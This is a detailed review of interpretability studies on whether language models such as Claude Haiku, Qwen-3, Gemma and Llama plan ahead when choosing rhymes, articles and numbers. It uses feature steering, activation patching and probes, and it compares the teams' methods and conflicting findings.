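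Injecting a different rhyme word can change nearly all the content of a line. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light," Haiku originally wrote about a peaceful night. With "green" injected at the newline, before the first word of the next line, it wrote the equally coherent "Upon the meadow's verdant green". A whole-sentence plan would produce a shift like this, but so would a single planned word if the model chose each of the others in turn to lead towards it.

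To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to find "meadow" or "verdant" in the activations before the line began, and show that they could change one of them while leaving "green" in place. Haiku seems to hold alternative rhymes as separate, simultaneously active features. Lindsey and colleagues doubt that this could work for complex plans, because a model can't have a ready-made feature for every plan. They suggest that features would presumably have to combine, but they don't know how, and they list the representation of more complex goals among their open questions.

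## Agreement and rhyme in Qwen-3 under a stricter definition of planning

The Haiku experiments covered a single model whose weights aren't public, so they couldn't show whether planning depends on a model's size. Hanna and Ameisen studied that question in Qwen-3, a family of open models from Alibaba. They traced circuits in five sizes, from 0.6 billion parameters (0.6B) to 14B, and also checked the outputs of a 32B model. Their work isn't fully independent of the Haiku study, since Ameisen works at Anthropic and Hanna did the research on an Anthropic fellowship. But the models, transcoders and code are all public, so others can repeat it.

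Their definition requires both forward and backward planning, so they looked for tasks in which an early word has to agree with one the model hasn't written yet.

### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

"Someone who handles financial records is" should lead to "an accountant", and the model has to pick the article before it writes the noun. Hanna and Ameisen collected 458 descriptions of this kind, covering professions and other concrete nouns, and put one completed example in front of each to show the model what sort of answer they wanted. The right article was "a" in 353 cases, so a model that always wrote "a" would score 77 per cent. To avoid rewarding this, they measured recall separately for each article:

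recall of "an" = prompts where the model correctly predicts "an" / all prompts that need "an"

Recall of "a" was above 0.8 in every model. The 0.6B and 1.7B models never chose "an". Recall of "an" rose through the 4B and 8B models, but of the five models with traced circuits, only the 14B model scored above 0.8.

The smaller models could mostly produce the intended nouns. Given the correct article, models larger than 4B completed it with the intended noun more than 80 per cent of the time, and the smaller ones did moderately well. Given the wrong article, the best models still wrote the intended noun in 30 to 40 per cent of cases, producing phrases like "a accountant".

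In the circuit for the accountant prompt, Qwen-3 14B's accountant features are active at the word "is". They activate features that promote tokens beginning with "acc" and others that promote "an". The accountant features also respond to the word "accountant" in ordinary text, just as Haiku's rabbit features respond to "rabbit". They could therefore be active only because the model has correctly interpreted the description, so the case for planning depends on what happens when researchers change them.

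Hanna and Ameisen counted a feature as a planning feature if it was active at the end of the prompt and either promoted the planned noun (or its first part) or had that noun in at least five of the ten texts that activated it most. They set these features to zero on prompts where a model had chosen the right article, and multiplied them by five on prompts where it had not. Where "an" was correct, zeroing the features made it less likely and multiplying them made it much more likely. Neither change had much effect on prompts that needed "a", presumably because the models default to "a" unless something favors "an".

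As a control, they did the same to randomly chosen active features. Zeroing those occasionally did some harm, but multiplying them didn't help.

Multiplying the planning features also worked in the 4B and 8B models, so these models have a connection from the noun to the article but often don't use it. Hanna and Ameisen counted far fewer active planning features when these models wrongly chose "a" than when they correctly chose "an", which likely explains the errors. The two smallest models rarely had any active planning features, while the 14B model had many even when it was wrong.

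### Could something simpler produce the right article?

The accountant features might push the model towards "an" without any intermediate steps. A feature with activation a and output direction d adds a × d to the residual stream. If the model scores the token "an" by comparing the stream with a vector u, the feature raises that score directly by

a × (u · d)

Leaving out some rescaling, suppose that d happens to point partly along u, and that a separate mechanism promotes both "a" and "an" wherever an article belongs. The model would then choose the correct article without any features that connect the noun to its article.

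To test this, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the interventions while freezing all the other features at their original values, so the planning features could affect the output only directly. The effects became much weaker. Zeroing the planning features did less harm, and multiplying them by five now lowered the probability of the correct article as often as it raised it. So most of the effect must pass through other features, such as those that promote "an".

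When the same planning features were amplified while the models continued children's stories, the models often wrote the planned noun but seldom put "a" or "an" before it. This is further evidence against a built-in push towards the article. It also shows that a feature can cause a word to appear later without making the model write the article before it.

Another possibility is that the model treats "an accountant" as one long word that happens to span two tokens. Choosing "an" would then just be starting that word, not planning. Hanna and Ameisen answer this with a verb task. The model reads that there were 2 cats and 1 went away, and has to continue "Now, there" with "is 1". Other versions require "are" and a larger number. A model seems much less likely to store "is 1" as a single word.

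The 8B and larger models always chose "is" correctly on this task. The 4B model did slightly worse than chance and the two smallest failed, although all the models could do the subtraction. When the experimenters supplied "are" where the answer was 1, the small models still wrote "1", producing phrases like "there are 1 dog". The 14B and 32B models were more sensitive to agreement. When wrongly given "is", they tended to write "1" whatever the right answer was.

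Zeroing and multiplying the features for the planned number again changed the model's choice only for the rarer form, "is". Freezing the other features weakened these effects, but less than in the article task.

The verb task answers the objection about single units well, but the number of cats left is both a fact about the scene and the word that follows the verb. A model could work out that one cat remains and make the verb agree with that fact, without having settled on writing "1". The result meets Hanna and Ameisen's definition either way, because the definition covers planned concepts as well as planned words, but it is still a weaker sense of planning than choosing a rhyme.

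### Evidence from smaller models and other languages

Another kind of experiment also counts against the idea that models store articles and nouns together. In *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, Kim and Lee (2026) studied three instruction-tuned models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen2.5 and Gemma families. Allomorphs are alternative forms of the same word or ending, such as "a" and "an". In each model's token vectors, they found a single direction that separates words starting with a vowel sound from words starting with a consonant sound. They fitted this direction on ordinary words, where spelling and sound agree, and it correctly classified nearly all the exceptions, including "hour" and "university".

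They then built 500 artificial tokens, varied each one only along this direction, and had the models translate a Chinese sentence containing it. As the token's vector moved from the consonant side to the vowel side, the models' preference shifted from "a" to "an". The models had never seen these tokens after an article, so they couldn't have memorised the combination. This doesn't show planning, because the noun was already in the sentence to be translated.

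Kim and Lee's test on Wikipedia text is the relevant one for planning. They trained a linear map to predict the word after an article from the state just before the article. In late layers, the correct word was among the map's top five predictions about 90 per cent of the time. Scores were much lower at random positions in the same kind of text. They then used the map to find the direction for the upcoming word's sound and moved the state along it, which switched the article in 84 to 90 per cent of cases at the best layers.

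So models far smaller than 14B can anticipate the next noun well enough to choose its article. But Kim and Lee kept only examples in which the model had correctly predicted both the article and the following word, so their figures describe favourable cases and can't be compared directly with Hanna and Ameisen's recall scores. Their edit also changed only the expected sound, so it doesn't show how firmly the model had settled on a particular word. Maar and colleagues come closer to testing that: they steered models towards a different answer noun and found that the article changed to match.

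Hanna and Ameisen had less success with Spanish, where the article "el" or "la" depends on the gender of the noun. Recall of "la" improved with model size but never exceeded 0.6, and changing the planning features had little effect, mainly because the models had few of them. Those few often responded to the English word, which has no gender. The researchers suspect that Qwen-3 isn't very good at Spanish.

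Qwen-3 is much better at Chinese, which puts a measure word between a number and a noun, like "loaf" in "one loaf of bread". The right measure word depends on the noun that follows. Hanna and Ameisen wrote ten prompts with different measure words, weakened the features for one prompt's noun, and added the features for another's. The models switched to the matching measure word in about 20 to 52.2 per cent of cases, with larger models generally switching more often. With other features frozen, the effect was about half as large. This direct effect may be so large because some measure words are close in meaning to their nouns. Ten prompts is a small sample, but the result suggests that the mechanism isn't limited to English articles.

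### Couplets in Qwen-3

All these agreement tasks involve planning one or two tokens ahead. Hanna and Ameisen used couplets to test planning over a longer range. They had Qwen-3 32B write 985 opening lines on 43 topics, then asked each model for the next line. Using newly written lines made it unlikely that the models had memorised the poems. The 14B model produced a full rhyme about 60 per cent of the time, or about 80 per cent if matching vowels also counted, as in "craze" and "page".

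Given "Fury burns where calm once stayed," Qwen-3 14B wrote "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". The circuit for "laid" looks quite different from Haiku's. The model begins the second line with little sign of a plan. About halfway through, features appear that normally precede the end of a line of poetry. They make the model attend back to the end of the first line, which another group of features marks. Attention then copies information about the sound of "stayed" into the second line, and this information remains active until the model writes a rhyme.

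Several interventions support this account:

- Strengthening the features for an approaching line end, early in the second line, made models larger than 0.6B rhyme more than two tokens sooner than usual. Some of the results rhymed repeatedly, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".
- Reversing those features brought the rate of successful rhymes below 20 per cent in the same models, on couplets they had all rhymed correctly before.
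- Reversing the features that mark the end of the first line did similar damage, while the text stayed fluent.
- Blocking just five attention heads from reading the end of the first line also reduced rhyming, though by less.

The models represent a rhyme with separate features for its sounds, such as the vowel in "stayed" and its final "d". To change the rhyme, Hanna and Ameisen reversed these features at the end of the first line and added strongly amplified features from a couplet with a different rhyme. The 8B and 14B models then produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, a fairly large effect given that they rhyme successfully only about 60 per cent of the time without intervention.

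Hanna and Ameisen count this as forward planning. That reading is generous, since the features represent the sound of a word already in the text. A model that retrieved the rhyme sound only at the end of the line would respond to the intervention in the same way, and their circuit suggests that this is roughly what happens.

Their test for backward planning is more demanding. If a model adapts a line to its rhyme, a line written under steering should make the new rhyme easier to reach. They removed the last word from the original second line and from the steered one, then asked the steered model to finish both. It was about equally likely to produce the new rhyme in either case. Steering had changed the wording, and in the 8B and 14B models it changed it more than random sampling would, but the new wording didn't make the new rhyme easier to reach.

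Without steering, the models produced the original rhyme almost every time after the original wording, but only about 60 per cent of the time after the steered wording. At least part of this difference arose because the researchers had selected couplets that the model had already rhymed with exactly those words. Any remaining difference could mean that the original lines had been written to suit their rhymes.

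These results are good evidence against strong backward planning in Qwen-3 couplets, but a line often needs little preparation to end in a given rhyme sound, because many words share it. Haiku's candidates were particular words, "rabbit" and "habit", which constrain the rest of the line more. The results for the 8B and 14B models did lean slightly towards backward planning. Maar and colleagues, using a different method on a wider range of models, report clearer signs of it.

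### Short phrases in prose

A minority of the 14B model's couplet circuits contained features for a specific upcoming word. These features tended to appear where the rhyme needed a short lead-in. For example, a "night" feature was active before the model wrote "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen tested whether such features would produce the lead-in in other text. They took fragments of 5 to 15 tokens from simple children's stories, where a model is unlikely to have a strong plan already, and set the features to three, five or seven times their original values.

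One story originally continued "She saw a cat and started to follow it". Strengthening the "night" feature changed this to "She saw a cat in the night". Strengthening a "dream" feature led to phrases such as "recurring dream" and "American dream". In these examples the model wrote both the target word and words that lead naturally to it, as backward planning requires.

Hanna and Ameisen checked whether each output contained the target word, whether it was coherent up to that point, and whether the preceding words had adapted to the target. They used Claude, another language model, to judge coherence, but judged adaptation by hand on a sample because they found Claude's answers about it unreliable. Larger models produced the target word and adapted to it more often, but their outputs were no more coherent. Even with the 14B model, only 10 per cent of outputs met all three conditions.

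The researchers suggest that the features may work by promoting common phrases that end in the target word. This would still be planning by their definition, but only two or three tokens ahead. A model could do it by learning which phrases usually lead to "night", without any general ability to work back from a goal.

### How much depends on size

Backward planning in Qwen-3 improves with size on several tasks, but at different rates. The models master "is" at 8B and "an" at 14B, but still show little backward planning in couplets at 14B. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models acquire planning piecemeal, with separate mechanisms for separate tasks, starting with the common and useful cases.

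Ma and Rui found a steeper trend in the same family. They replaced the activations for the last word of a couplet's first line, at every layer, with those from a line ending in a different rhyme. They then did the same at the line break. The table gives the percentage of second lines that took the new rhyme, out of 100 for each model and position:

| Qwen-3 model | Swap at the last word | Swap at the line break |
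|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 1 | 7 |
| 1.7B | 15 | 2 |
| 4B | 42 | 7 |
| 8B | 53 | 2 |
| 14B | 63 | 7 |
| 32B | 76 | 1 |

Much of the increase probably comes from better rhyming. A model that can't rhyme won't follow a new rhyme word any more than the old one, and Hanna and Ameisen found that the smallest Qwen-3 models rhyme poorly. The swap at the last word also changes the model's representation of a word it has already read. At the line break, where Haiku seemed to hold its chosen rhyme, the effect stays close to zero at every model size. The article and prose tests are therefore better evidence that planning increases with scale.

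Comparisons between model sizes also depend on the tools. In Jacopin's rhyme experiments, steering raised the probability of a chosen word 157-fold in Qwen-3 0.6B and 16-fold in the 1.7B model. All the probabilities stayed below five in a million, so these results are weak evidence about planning. Jacopin points out that transcoders may be better trained for some model sizes than for others. This could also affect Hanna and Ameisen's counts of planning features, but not their recall scores, which don't involve transcoders.

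### Planning and improvisation in Gemma 2 2B

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* reports that Google's Gemma 2 2B sometimes plans, at least by the paper's own criteria, though the trend in Qwen-3 might suggest that a 2-billion-parameter model would hardly plan at all. The study uses sparse autoencoders, which, like transcoders, break activations into features that are mostly inactive. Its test for planning is meant to work on any task and at any distance.

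Suppose the model is about to write token yₙ and will later write yₘ. A feature with output direction W, active at some earlier position, counts as a planning feature if it passes two tests. Under "future-token encoding", yₘ must be among the tokens that W promotes most strongly. Under "precursor influence", the researchers subtract a multiple of W from the residual stream at that position,

h → h − αW

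and let the model write the text again. The next token yₙ has to change, at least one token between yₙ and yₘ has to change, and yₘ has to disappear. If a feature encodes yₘ but matters only just before the model writes it, they call this improvisation. They leave a case undecided if yₘ was already in the prompt or if steering turned the output into nonsense.

They couldn't test every combination because there were 26 layers with about 16,000 features in each, and the prompts were around 100 tokens long. They first kept the features needed to recover at least 60 per cent of the model's prediction of yₙ, then discarded those that didn't encode a later token, and steered the rest in groups.

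They gave the instruction-tuned Gemma the same carrot couplet that Haiku had completed. It answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature met both criteria at any point in the line. Features for "habit" had an effect only at the last word, where information about the sound of "grab it" combined with information about compulsion from "had to". Gemma had produced a good rhyme by improvising. Jacopin later tested the version without instruction tuning on other poems and also found no rhyme plan at the line break.

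The results for code were more mixed. The researchers took 60 basic Python problems that the model solves correctly. They classified 13 cases as planning and 11 as improvisation, leaving 36 without a clear classification.

In one of the planning cases, the model had to write a function that sorts pairs by their second value. It had written "sorted(marks" and was about to continue with ", key=lambda x: x[1])", where the "1" selects the second value because Python counts from zero. A feature promoting "1" was already active at "sorted", and when the researchers suppressed it, the model closed the bracket at once and left out the sorting rule. In another problem, the model had to arrange digits into the largest possible number, and it began by sorting them. When the researchers suppressed the feature for "sort", the model wrote a program that returned the largest single digit.

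In both cases an early change altered the whole approach to the problem, a larger effect than a change of article. But the evidence for each case is weaker than in the Qwen-3 study. Strong steering can disrupt code for reasons unrelated to the target token, and the criteria exclude only visibly incoherent outputs. In a third example, a formula for tetrahedral numbers, the paper's main text gives "2" as the planned token, but its appendix lists "1" as the suppressed token. "1" already appears in that prompt, so if the appendix is right, the case should have been left undecided.

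The criteria are also looser than Hanna and Ameisen's in one respect. Precursor influence requires that the intermediate words change, but not that the original words made the planned token easier to reach. Steering also changed the intermediate words in Qwen-3's couplets, but Hanna and Ameisen found no clear backward planning there. So the code results don't show that Gemma 2 2B plans better than the larger Qwen-3 models.

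The researchers also compared the instruction-tuned Gemma with its base version, which was only pre-trained. The base model solved all 11 improvisation problems but only 7 of the 13 planning problems. It often had plans, but some were bad. On the digits problem, its plan was "max" instead of "sort", and the tuned model made the same mistake when the researchers suppressed "sort". They conclude that instruction tuning improves a model's choice of plan without creating the ability to plan. The sample is small, though, and the planning problems may simply have been harder.

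Hanna and Ameisen's comparison of base and tuned models is broadly consistent with this. Most base Qwen-3 models were slightly better than the tuned ones at choosing "an", so that skill must come from pre-training. On the verb task, only the tuned models reached high recall of "is", even though the base models could also do the subtraction.

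## The rhyme experiment repeated on open models

Several teams have tested whether models with public weights plan rhymes as Haiku does. Maar and colleagues ran the broadest search, covering 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. Nearly all the models were tested in both base and instruction-tuned versions. The team used steering rather than transcoders because training a transcoder takes days on a high-end graphics card, even for a modest-sized model.

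### Steering one token

Maar and colleagues chose ten groups of rhyming words, such as words ending in "-ight", and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 105 opening lines for each. They computed steering vectors from 85 of these and kept 20 for testing. To turn a rhyme from group A into one from group B, they used

s = m × (average of h over opening lines in B − average of h over opening lines in A)

where h is the residual stream at one token and layer, and m is 1.5. They computed and added s at one token, either the last word of the opening line or the newline after it.

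Given "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Steering at the last word worked in every model. Most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they produced the original rhyme without steering. The exceptions were the base versions of Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which rhyme poorly even without steering.

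For each model and pair of rhymes, the team kept the layer and position where steering worked best. They describe only training and test lines, so they may have chosen these using the test lines, which would slightly inflate the results.

Jacopin repeated the steering on three of the models. The share of lines that rhymed fell from 60 to 30 per cent in Llama 3.2 3B, but slightly weaker steering raised it by 20 points in Gemma 2 2B. Jacopin notes that the steering vectors range in length from 4.0 in Llama 3.2 1B to 116.1 in Gemma 2 2B, so multiplying them all by 1.5 doesn't disturb every model equally. This is a good reason to be cautious about ranking models by how well they respond to steering. It matters less for the basic result, because Jacopin steered at a layer four-fifths of the way through each model, whereas Maar and colleagues usually found early layers best for the last word.

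### Writing the last word again

In the bird couplet, steering changed the rhyme and several words before it. Maar and colleagues used a regeneration test to find out whether such changes help the model reach its rhyme. They gave a model a second line it had written, without the first line or the final word, and asked it to supply the missing word.

One of their lines is "And stood for years, enduring every trick", written to rhyme with "brick". In the test, the model is given only "And stood for years, enduring every", with no sign that the line belongs to a poem. If it still tends to write a word ending in "-ick", the remaining words must make that rhyme more likely. The team estimated the chance rate from how often the regenerated words fell into the other rhyme groups. All the models scored above that rate.

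They then ran the test on lines written under steering. The new rhyme reappeared about as often as the original rhyme had in unsteered lines. This suggests that steering had changed the earlier words to suit the new ending, as backward planning requires.

The subject of a poem could produce some of the same effect. An opening line that ends in "night" makes a second line about stars more likely, and a line about stars often ends in "light" or "bright" whether or not the model uses sound to choose the word. The steered lines are better evidence because they follow an opening line written for a different rhyme. But the steering vector is an average over lines ending in words like "night" and "light", so it may also encode some of their subject matter. The team rebuilt training sets in which one word was too common, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

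They also compared the model's predictions throughout the second line with and without steering. In one example from Gemma 3 27B, steering changed the most likely word after the opening "Now" from "it" to "all". The rhyme can therefore influence a line almost from its start, although a changed prediction doesn't show that the new word makes the rhyme easier to reach.

### Questions with one-word answers

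Maar and colleagues ran a similar experiment on questions, using pairs of nouns that take different articles, such as "an elephant" and "a whale". At the end of a question, they steered the model towards the other noun. The prompt then continued with "Answer:", so the model predicted the article from a later position than the one they steered.

In all 23 models, steering shifted the balance between "a" and "an" to suit the new noun, but the noun itself was harder to change. When a question strongly suggested one answer, steering produced the other answer much less often than a direct question about it would have. Steering worked better on neutral questions such as "What large mammal is endangered?" The team suspects that information about the answer is spread over several positions and layers, so changing it in one place is often not enough.

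A smaller experiment on Gemma 3 27B used subtraction problems like those Hanna and Ameisen gave to Qwen-3. After a question about 7 keys, 4 of which were lost, the model normally continues "Now there" with "are 3". Steering towards "1" made it write "is" in 93 per cent of samples and "1" in 58 per cent. When the researchers instead typed "is" into the prompt, the model never wrote "1", so steering must have changed the number in some way other than through the verb.

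The averages over all the test questions are much weaker. Where the answer was 3, steering produced "is" in 9.4 per cent of cases and "1" in 9.0 per cent. Each answer had only ten test questions, so one question as responsive as the keys example could account for nearly all the changed verbs. In the opposite direction, steering changed "is" to "are" in 52.8 per cent of cases but never changed the number to 3. This could happen if the model treated the answer as plural without having chosen a number.

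### Two attention heads in Gemma 2 9B

To see how the rhyme affects the second line, Maar and colleagues examined the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, which also responds to steering at the newline. They looked at points where the steered and unsteered versions of the second line diverged. For example, when the first line was "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick", the unsteered model followed "enduring" in the second line with "every trick", while the model steered towards "-ain" preferred "sun and rain".

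At each such point they compared the model's scores for the first token of the two continuations. They then ran the model without steering but gave two attention heads, one in layer 30 and one in layer 31, the outputs they have under steering. The share of the effect that this patch recovered is

(patched difference − unsteered difference) / (steered difference − unsteered difference)

For the brick couplet, the difference in favour of the steered continuation was −2.6 without steering, 5.48 with steering and 4.61 with the patch. The two heads recovered 7.21 of the 8.08 increase from steering, or 89 per cent. In three other couplets they recovered 59, 66 and 93 per cent. In the 66 per cent case, the model's original wording still scored higher than the steered continuation.

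Four couplets are a small sample, and the researchers picked points where steering had a large effect. Still, two heads account for a strikingly large share of that effect. Throughout the second line, they attend to the last word of the first line and to the newline, but they affect the next word only at certain points, usually towards the end. These heads contribute little in question answering, where a head in layer 39 seems more important. The researchers infer that the two tasks use different circuits, as Hanna and Ameisen found for agreement and rhyme in Qwen-3.

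### Why two teams disagree about couplets

Hanna and Ameisen found no strong backward planning in Qwen-3 couplets: the wording a model produced under steering did not make the new rhyme easier to reach. Maar and colleagues found signs of backward planning in every model they tested, including several from the same family. Much of the disagreement comes from what each team gave the model when asking for the last word:

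| | Maar and colleagues | Hanna and Ameisen |
|---|---|---|
| First line of the couplet | removed | kept |
| Steering as the model writes the last word | off | on |
| Main comparison | how often other rhymes appear by chance | the same steered model finishing its original line |

The regeneration test and Hanna and Ameisen's measure might disagree about the two versions of the brick couplet when the new rhyme is in "-ain". Without the first line, a model given "enduring sun and" will probably write "rain", while little in "enduring every" favours a word in "-ain". The regeneration test would show this as a clear difference. If the model still has the first line and an experimenter steers it towards "-ain", it could finish the second version with "every pain" or "every strain". Hanna and Ameisen's measure might then give both versions the same score, even though "sun and" leads more naturally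 to the rhyme.

The regeneration test can therefore detect a slight bias towards a rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen tested whether that bias helps a model that is already aiming for the rhyme, and found that it made little difference in Qwen-3. Both results can be correct, since we would expect a weak bias if models usually prepare only the last few words, as with "sun and rain", and can often find a rhyme without preparing.

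Differences in steering may also contribute to the disagreement. Hanna and Ameisen changed individual features for vowel and consonant sounds, which they found with a rule that misses many relevant features. An average over 85 lines includes anything that distinguishes the two rhymes, so it may be a stronger intervention but is also more likely to bring in subject matter. Nobody has yet applied both tests to the same steered couplets, which would show how much of the disagreement comes from the measure alone.

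Maar and colleagues have more direct evidence, from more models, on the narrower question of whether the earlier words favour the rhyme. Their evidence doesn't show that the whole line leads up to the ending, because the test deletes only one word, and a short phrase such as "in a golden" could produce a high score by itself.

### Reading a rhyme at the newline

In Haiku, the features for the planned rhyme were active at the newline, before the second line began. Maar and colleagues found that steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Ma and Rui studied position directly in Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models with up to 70 billion parameters.

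They first tested how far ahead linear probes could predict tokens in ordinary text. They had the largest model in each family continue passages from the Pile, a large collection of text from many sources, and trained probes on 1,000 passages to predict the token k places ahead. On 200 further passages, accuracy fell steadily as k increased. At eight tokens ahead, the probes did no better at any layer than guessing from token frequency.

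If a model chose the exact words of its prose well in advance and stored them in an easily readable form, the probes in this control should have found some sign of them eight tokens ahead. The probes could still miss a looser plan. For example, a model might have decided to mention an owl without fixing where in the sentence the word would go, which would be little help to a probe that has to predict the token at one exact distance.

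Ma and Rui also trained probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the last word of the second line, which came about eight tokens after the newline on average. Probes at the newline did far better than probes predicting eight tokens ahead in ordinary text. They also did better than probes at the first word of the second line, and the gap grew with model size. In Gemma 3, it rose from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. In the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, it was indistinguishable from zero in models of up to 8 billion parameters and clear in the largest.

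Part of the contrast with ordinary prose comes from the text itself, because an opening line that ends in "fright" leaves only a few likely rhymes. A probe could therefore learn to predict "night" from a newline state that encodes only "fright". Ma and Rui compared their probes with word frequencies and with probes at other positions, but not with a predictor that sees the opening line. They acknowledge that the newline may passively collect information about the rhyme that the model never uses.

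### Patching the newline

Ma and Rui tested whether models use this information by writing five pairs of opening lines that differ in their last word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". They swapped the residual stream at one position and layer, then sampled the second line 20 times for each pair.

In Gemma-3-27B, swapping the activation at the rhyme word redirected the rhyme in the early layers but lost much of its effect around layer 30, at about the depth where swapping the activation at the newline became effective. The newline swap worked best in layer 33, where it produced the new rhyme in 63 per cent of lines (95 per cent confidence interval 48 to 78). The interval is wide because there were only five pairs, with rates ranging from 40 to 90 per cent. The printed prompts already include the first words of the second line, such as "and hoped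 that", so the change at the newline could affect the rhyme only through attention from later positions.

Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B behaved differently. Swapping the newline had almost no effect at any layer, while swapping the rhyme word worked throughout. Ma and Rui also swapped all the layers at once. The table shows the percentage of second lines that took the new rhyme, for the two families not covered earlier:

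| Model | Swap at the rhyme word | Swap at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 1B | 37 | 1 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 78 | 0 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85 | 67 |
| Llama-3 1B | 59 | 2 |
| Llama-3 3B | 87 | 0 |
| Llama-3 8B | 79 | 0 |
| Llama-3 70B | 75 | 2 |

Replacing the rhyme word's activations with zeros, or with activations from an unrelated sentence about the weather, almost never produced the new rhyme, so the original patches did more than disrupt the model. Ma and Rui repeated the comparison on much more data using steering vectors. Steering at the newline succeeded in 85 to 95 per cent of cases between layers 30 and 40 of Gemma-3-27B and had no clear effect in the other two large models. Because the two methods agree, the contrast between models is more convincing than it would be from five prompt pairs alone.

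Size alone can't explain which models use the newline, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama doesn't. Maar and colleagues successfully steered the newline in Gemma 2 9B, which Ma and Rui didn't test. That model is smaller than the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, which showed no effect. The design or training of certain Gemma models may encourage them to use the newline, but neither team has identified the cause.

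### Five heads that move the rhyme

Ma and Rui then looked for the components that carry the rhyme to the newline in Gemma-3-27B. Patching one attention head at a time had no effect, so they ranked the heads in layers 27 to 45 by how strongly each attends from the newline to the rhyme word, and patched the top heads together. Patching the top three had almost no effect, even though they put at least 95 per cent of their attention on the rhyme word. Patching the top five, all in layers 28 and 30, changed the rhyme in 46 per cent of lines.

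Their more exact test isolates the route from the rhyme word through these heads to the newline. It has two stages:

1. Run the original prompt with only the rhyme word's residual stream replaced, and save what the five heads then write at the newline.
2. Run the unmodified prompt, but insert those saved outputs at the newline.

The second run keeps the original rhyme word and changes only what the five heads write at the newline. It produced the new rhyme in 57 per cent of lines. Ma and Rui got 63 per cent by replacing the newline's entire residual stream at the best layer, so changing the five heads alone achieved about 90 per cent of that rate. Patching random sets of heads had no effect, and neither did patching the feed-forward networks at the newline.

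The 90 per cent figure is imprecise because both rates come from the same five pairs, and the interval for the recovered share extends above 100 per cent. Patching more heads made the patch less effective, down to 32 per cent with fifteen. But the result shows that Gemma-3-27B uses a small set of heads to copy information about the rhyme to the newline, and that this copy can determine the ending even when the original rhyme word is in place.

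### A corrected claim about small models

In April 2026, Jacopin reported what looked like an independent replication of the Haiku result in two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The Gemma prompt was a four-line poem that stopped just before its last word. Jacopin suppressed features for the expected rhyme and injected a feature for "around" at one token position at a time. The probability of "around" rose from about 5 in 100 million to 0.457 when the feature was injected at the prompt's final token, and hardly changed when it was injected anywhere else.

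In Haiku, the intervention worked only at the newline, several words before the rhyme. In Jacopin's experiment, it worked only at the position that predicts the rhyme itself, so the result is compatible with improvisation. In a July 2026 correction, Jacopin acknowledged that the experiment had reproduced an effect limited to a narrow position, but not the planning site, and that further tests had found that the newline had no causal effect in either model.

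The correction also withdrew an analysis that had seemed to show rhyme features active at the final token. The code had read the activations from the wrong point in each layer, and the values at the correct point were exactly zero.

Jacopin published the further tests in September. The April prompts had left the model nothing to plan, so the new ones ended at a newline and the model had to write the whole fourth line. Injecting "around" at that newline made it the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples from Gemma 2 2B, but the rhyme didn't change. A typical result was "Around the town, she went about", which still ends in the "-out" sound that the rhyme scheme required. The signal injected at the newline therefore affected the next word but had no lasting effect on the line's ending.

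The features in these tests could be the wrong ones. Jacopin found them by looking for features that promote particular words, whereas the Haiku team traced theirs back from a rhyme the model had written. So Jacopin also patched the newline in Gemma 2 2B without features, replacing its whole residual stream at every layer with the one from a poem that differed only in the last word of the third line. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the patch, a difference that was not statistically significant. The test was large enough to detect a change in about 1.4 per cent of lines. The two newline states were measurably different, so the newline carried some information about the preceding word, but replacing its state had no detectable effect on the rhyme.

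Jacopin describes the Haiku mechanism as "not recovered" in these models, rather than refuted. That seems right, because Gemma 2 2B rhymes on only 20 to 42 per cent of prompts of this kind, and its behaviour doesn't settle what a much larger model does. Jacopin's result agrees with Ma and Rui's finding that small models don't use the newline, and with the improvised carrot couplet that *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* traced in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B.

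### A stored plan or a word read again

In most of these models, the rhyme word itself is the only place before the second line where an intervention reliably changes the rhyme. But swapping the activations of "fright" for those of "fear" at every layer is almost the same as replacing "fright" with "fear" in the prompt. That edit would also make the second line rhyme with "fear", and it wouldn't be evidence of a plan. The model may just attend to that word when it generates the rhyme.

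The evidence from Qwen3 and Llama 3 doesn't rule out this objection. Steering at the rhyme word would change the second line's ending even if that position held only a record of how the first line ended, which any model that rhymes must have. Hanna and Ameisen describe a circuit in Qwen3 14B that is close to what the objection describes, in which attention retrieves the sound of the first line's ending partway through the second line.

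The newline in Gemma 3 27B is a harder case because the rhyme word isn't at that position, so the model has to move information about the word there. Maar and colleagues blocked attention to different positions while this model wrote couplets. It did not rhyme well when they blocked both the rhyme word and the newline. When they blocked only one, it still rhymed and its lines led towards the rhyme, though slightly less well than with both available. The newline therefore holds enough information about the rhyme for the model to use it in place of the word.

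A feature in Gemma 2 9B suggests that the copying serves a purpose. It responds to words that rhyme with "night" and to the newline after a first line ending in such a word, but not to the newline after the second line, when no further rhyme is needed. This looks like pre-caching, but the model may be storing only the sound of a word already in the text.

To tell whether a model has chosen a particular word or only stored a rhyme sound, an experimenter has to change the planned word while keeping the rhyme the same. The Haiku experiment did this with "rabbit" and "habit", which both rhyme with "grab it", and left the opening line unchanged. Maar and colleagues tried something similar by steering between "night" and "light" at the newline, after an opening line ending in "tight", which favors neither word when the model attends back to it.

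Steering changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B, less than when the same method steers between different rhymes. The larger effect might mean that Gemma 3 27B stores information about a particular word at the newline. However, Maar and colleagues built these vectors from a handful of opening lines written to suggest either "night" or "light", so the vectors may have changed the subject of the poem instead. They also tested the vectors on only one opening line. They conclude that planning for specific words may emerge in larger models, a reasonable guess based on very little data.

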